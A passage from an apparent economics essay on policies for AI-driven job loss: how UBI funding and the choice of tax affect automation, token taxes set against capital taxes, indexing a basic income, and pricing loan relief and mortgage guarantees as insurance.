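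The finding about UBI also assumes that the funding doesn't change what a worker costs the firm. If a 10% payroll tax on employers paid for the grant, each automated job would save the firm another $8,400, and the firms would automate 76.5% of jobs instead of 66.5%. In practice, employers would probably pass much of the tax on to workers through lower wages, which would weaken the effect. Funding the grant with a tax on automation would instead lead firms to automate fewer jobs. The choice of tax could affect the number of layoffs more than the choice between a universal grant and a targeted one.

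### If machines could do every job

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) favours taxing capital, which does nothing to slow automation in the layoff model, and ranks a token tax as the least effective policy in the long run. These findings conflict with the layoff model less than they appear to, because the paper examines who receives the income, not whether firms automate too much.

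In their framework, AI eventually does every essential task better than people. Software becomes abundant, and the scarce input is the physical equipment that runs it, such as chips and robots. Nearly all income goes to the owners of that equipment, so a tax on software use, such as a token tax, would raise almost nothing. In the short run, while AI companies still earn large profits, a token tax could reduce inequality at least as much as a capital tax. Wossnig, by contrast, expects the lasting profits to go to the owners of the AI models. Neither paper can settle who will earn those profits, and that uncertainty is a good reason not to fund a permanent programme with a token tax alone.

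Growiec and colleagues also warn that a UBI fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If average income is $100,000 and grows by 6% a year, a fixed grant of $12,000 falls from 12% of average income to under 4% in 20 years. They would link the grant to total capital income. Another option, which they call universal basic capital, is for the government to give everyone equal, non-transferable rights to a share of capital income. Those payments would grow with capital income automatically, so there would be no indexing rule for capital owners to lobby against.

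For the example borrower, the dollar amount matters more at first. A fixed grant would cover the same share of a fixed mortgage payment for 30 years. It would help a tenant or a later home buyer much less if rents and house prices rose with capital owners' incomes.

### Loan relief as insurance

Lower student loan payments and government mortgage guarantees cost money even though no one sends a cheque, so they can look cheaper than wage insurance. On the $48,000 salary, the borrower pays $160 a month under the Repayment Assistance Plan. Thirty years of those payments are worth about $24,000 today at 7% interest, so the government has in effect given up $16,000 of a $40,000 loan. That is more than the $10,000 the old wage insurance scheme would have paid.

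A mortgage guarantee is harder to price because most years are uneventful. Suppose the government guarantees a million mortgages of $300,000. In 19 years out of 20 it loses 0.12% of the total, or $360 million. In the other year, mass layoffs raise the loss to 3%, or $9 billion. The average is $792 million a year, so a government that set its premiums to cover an ordinary year would charge less than half the expected cost.

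Federal law already requires agencies to record the expected lifetime cost of most loans and guarantees when they make them. But the calculation uses the government's own low borrowing rate, so it leaves out the charge a private insurer would add for the risk that many borrowers default together while tax revenue is also falling. If Congress promised to cut mortgage payments for borrowers displaced by AI, it could record the full price of that insurance, including the risk charge, in that year's budget and set money aside before claims arrived.
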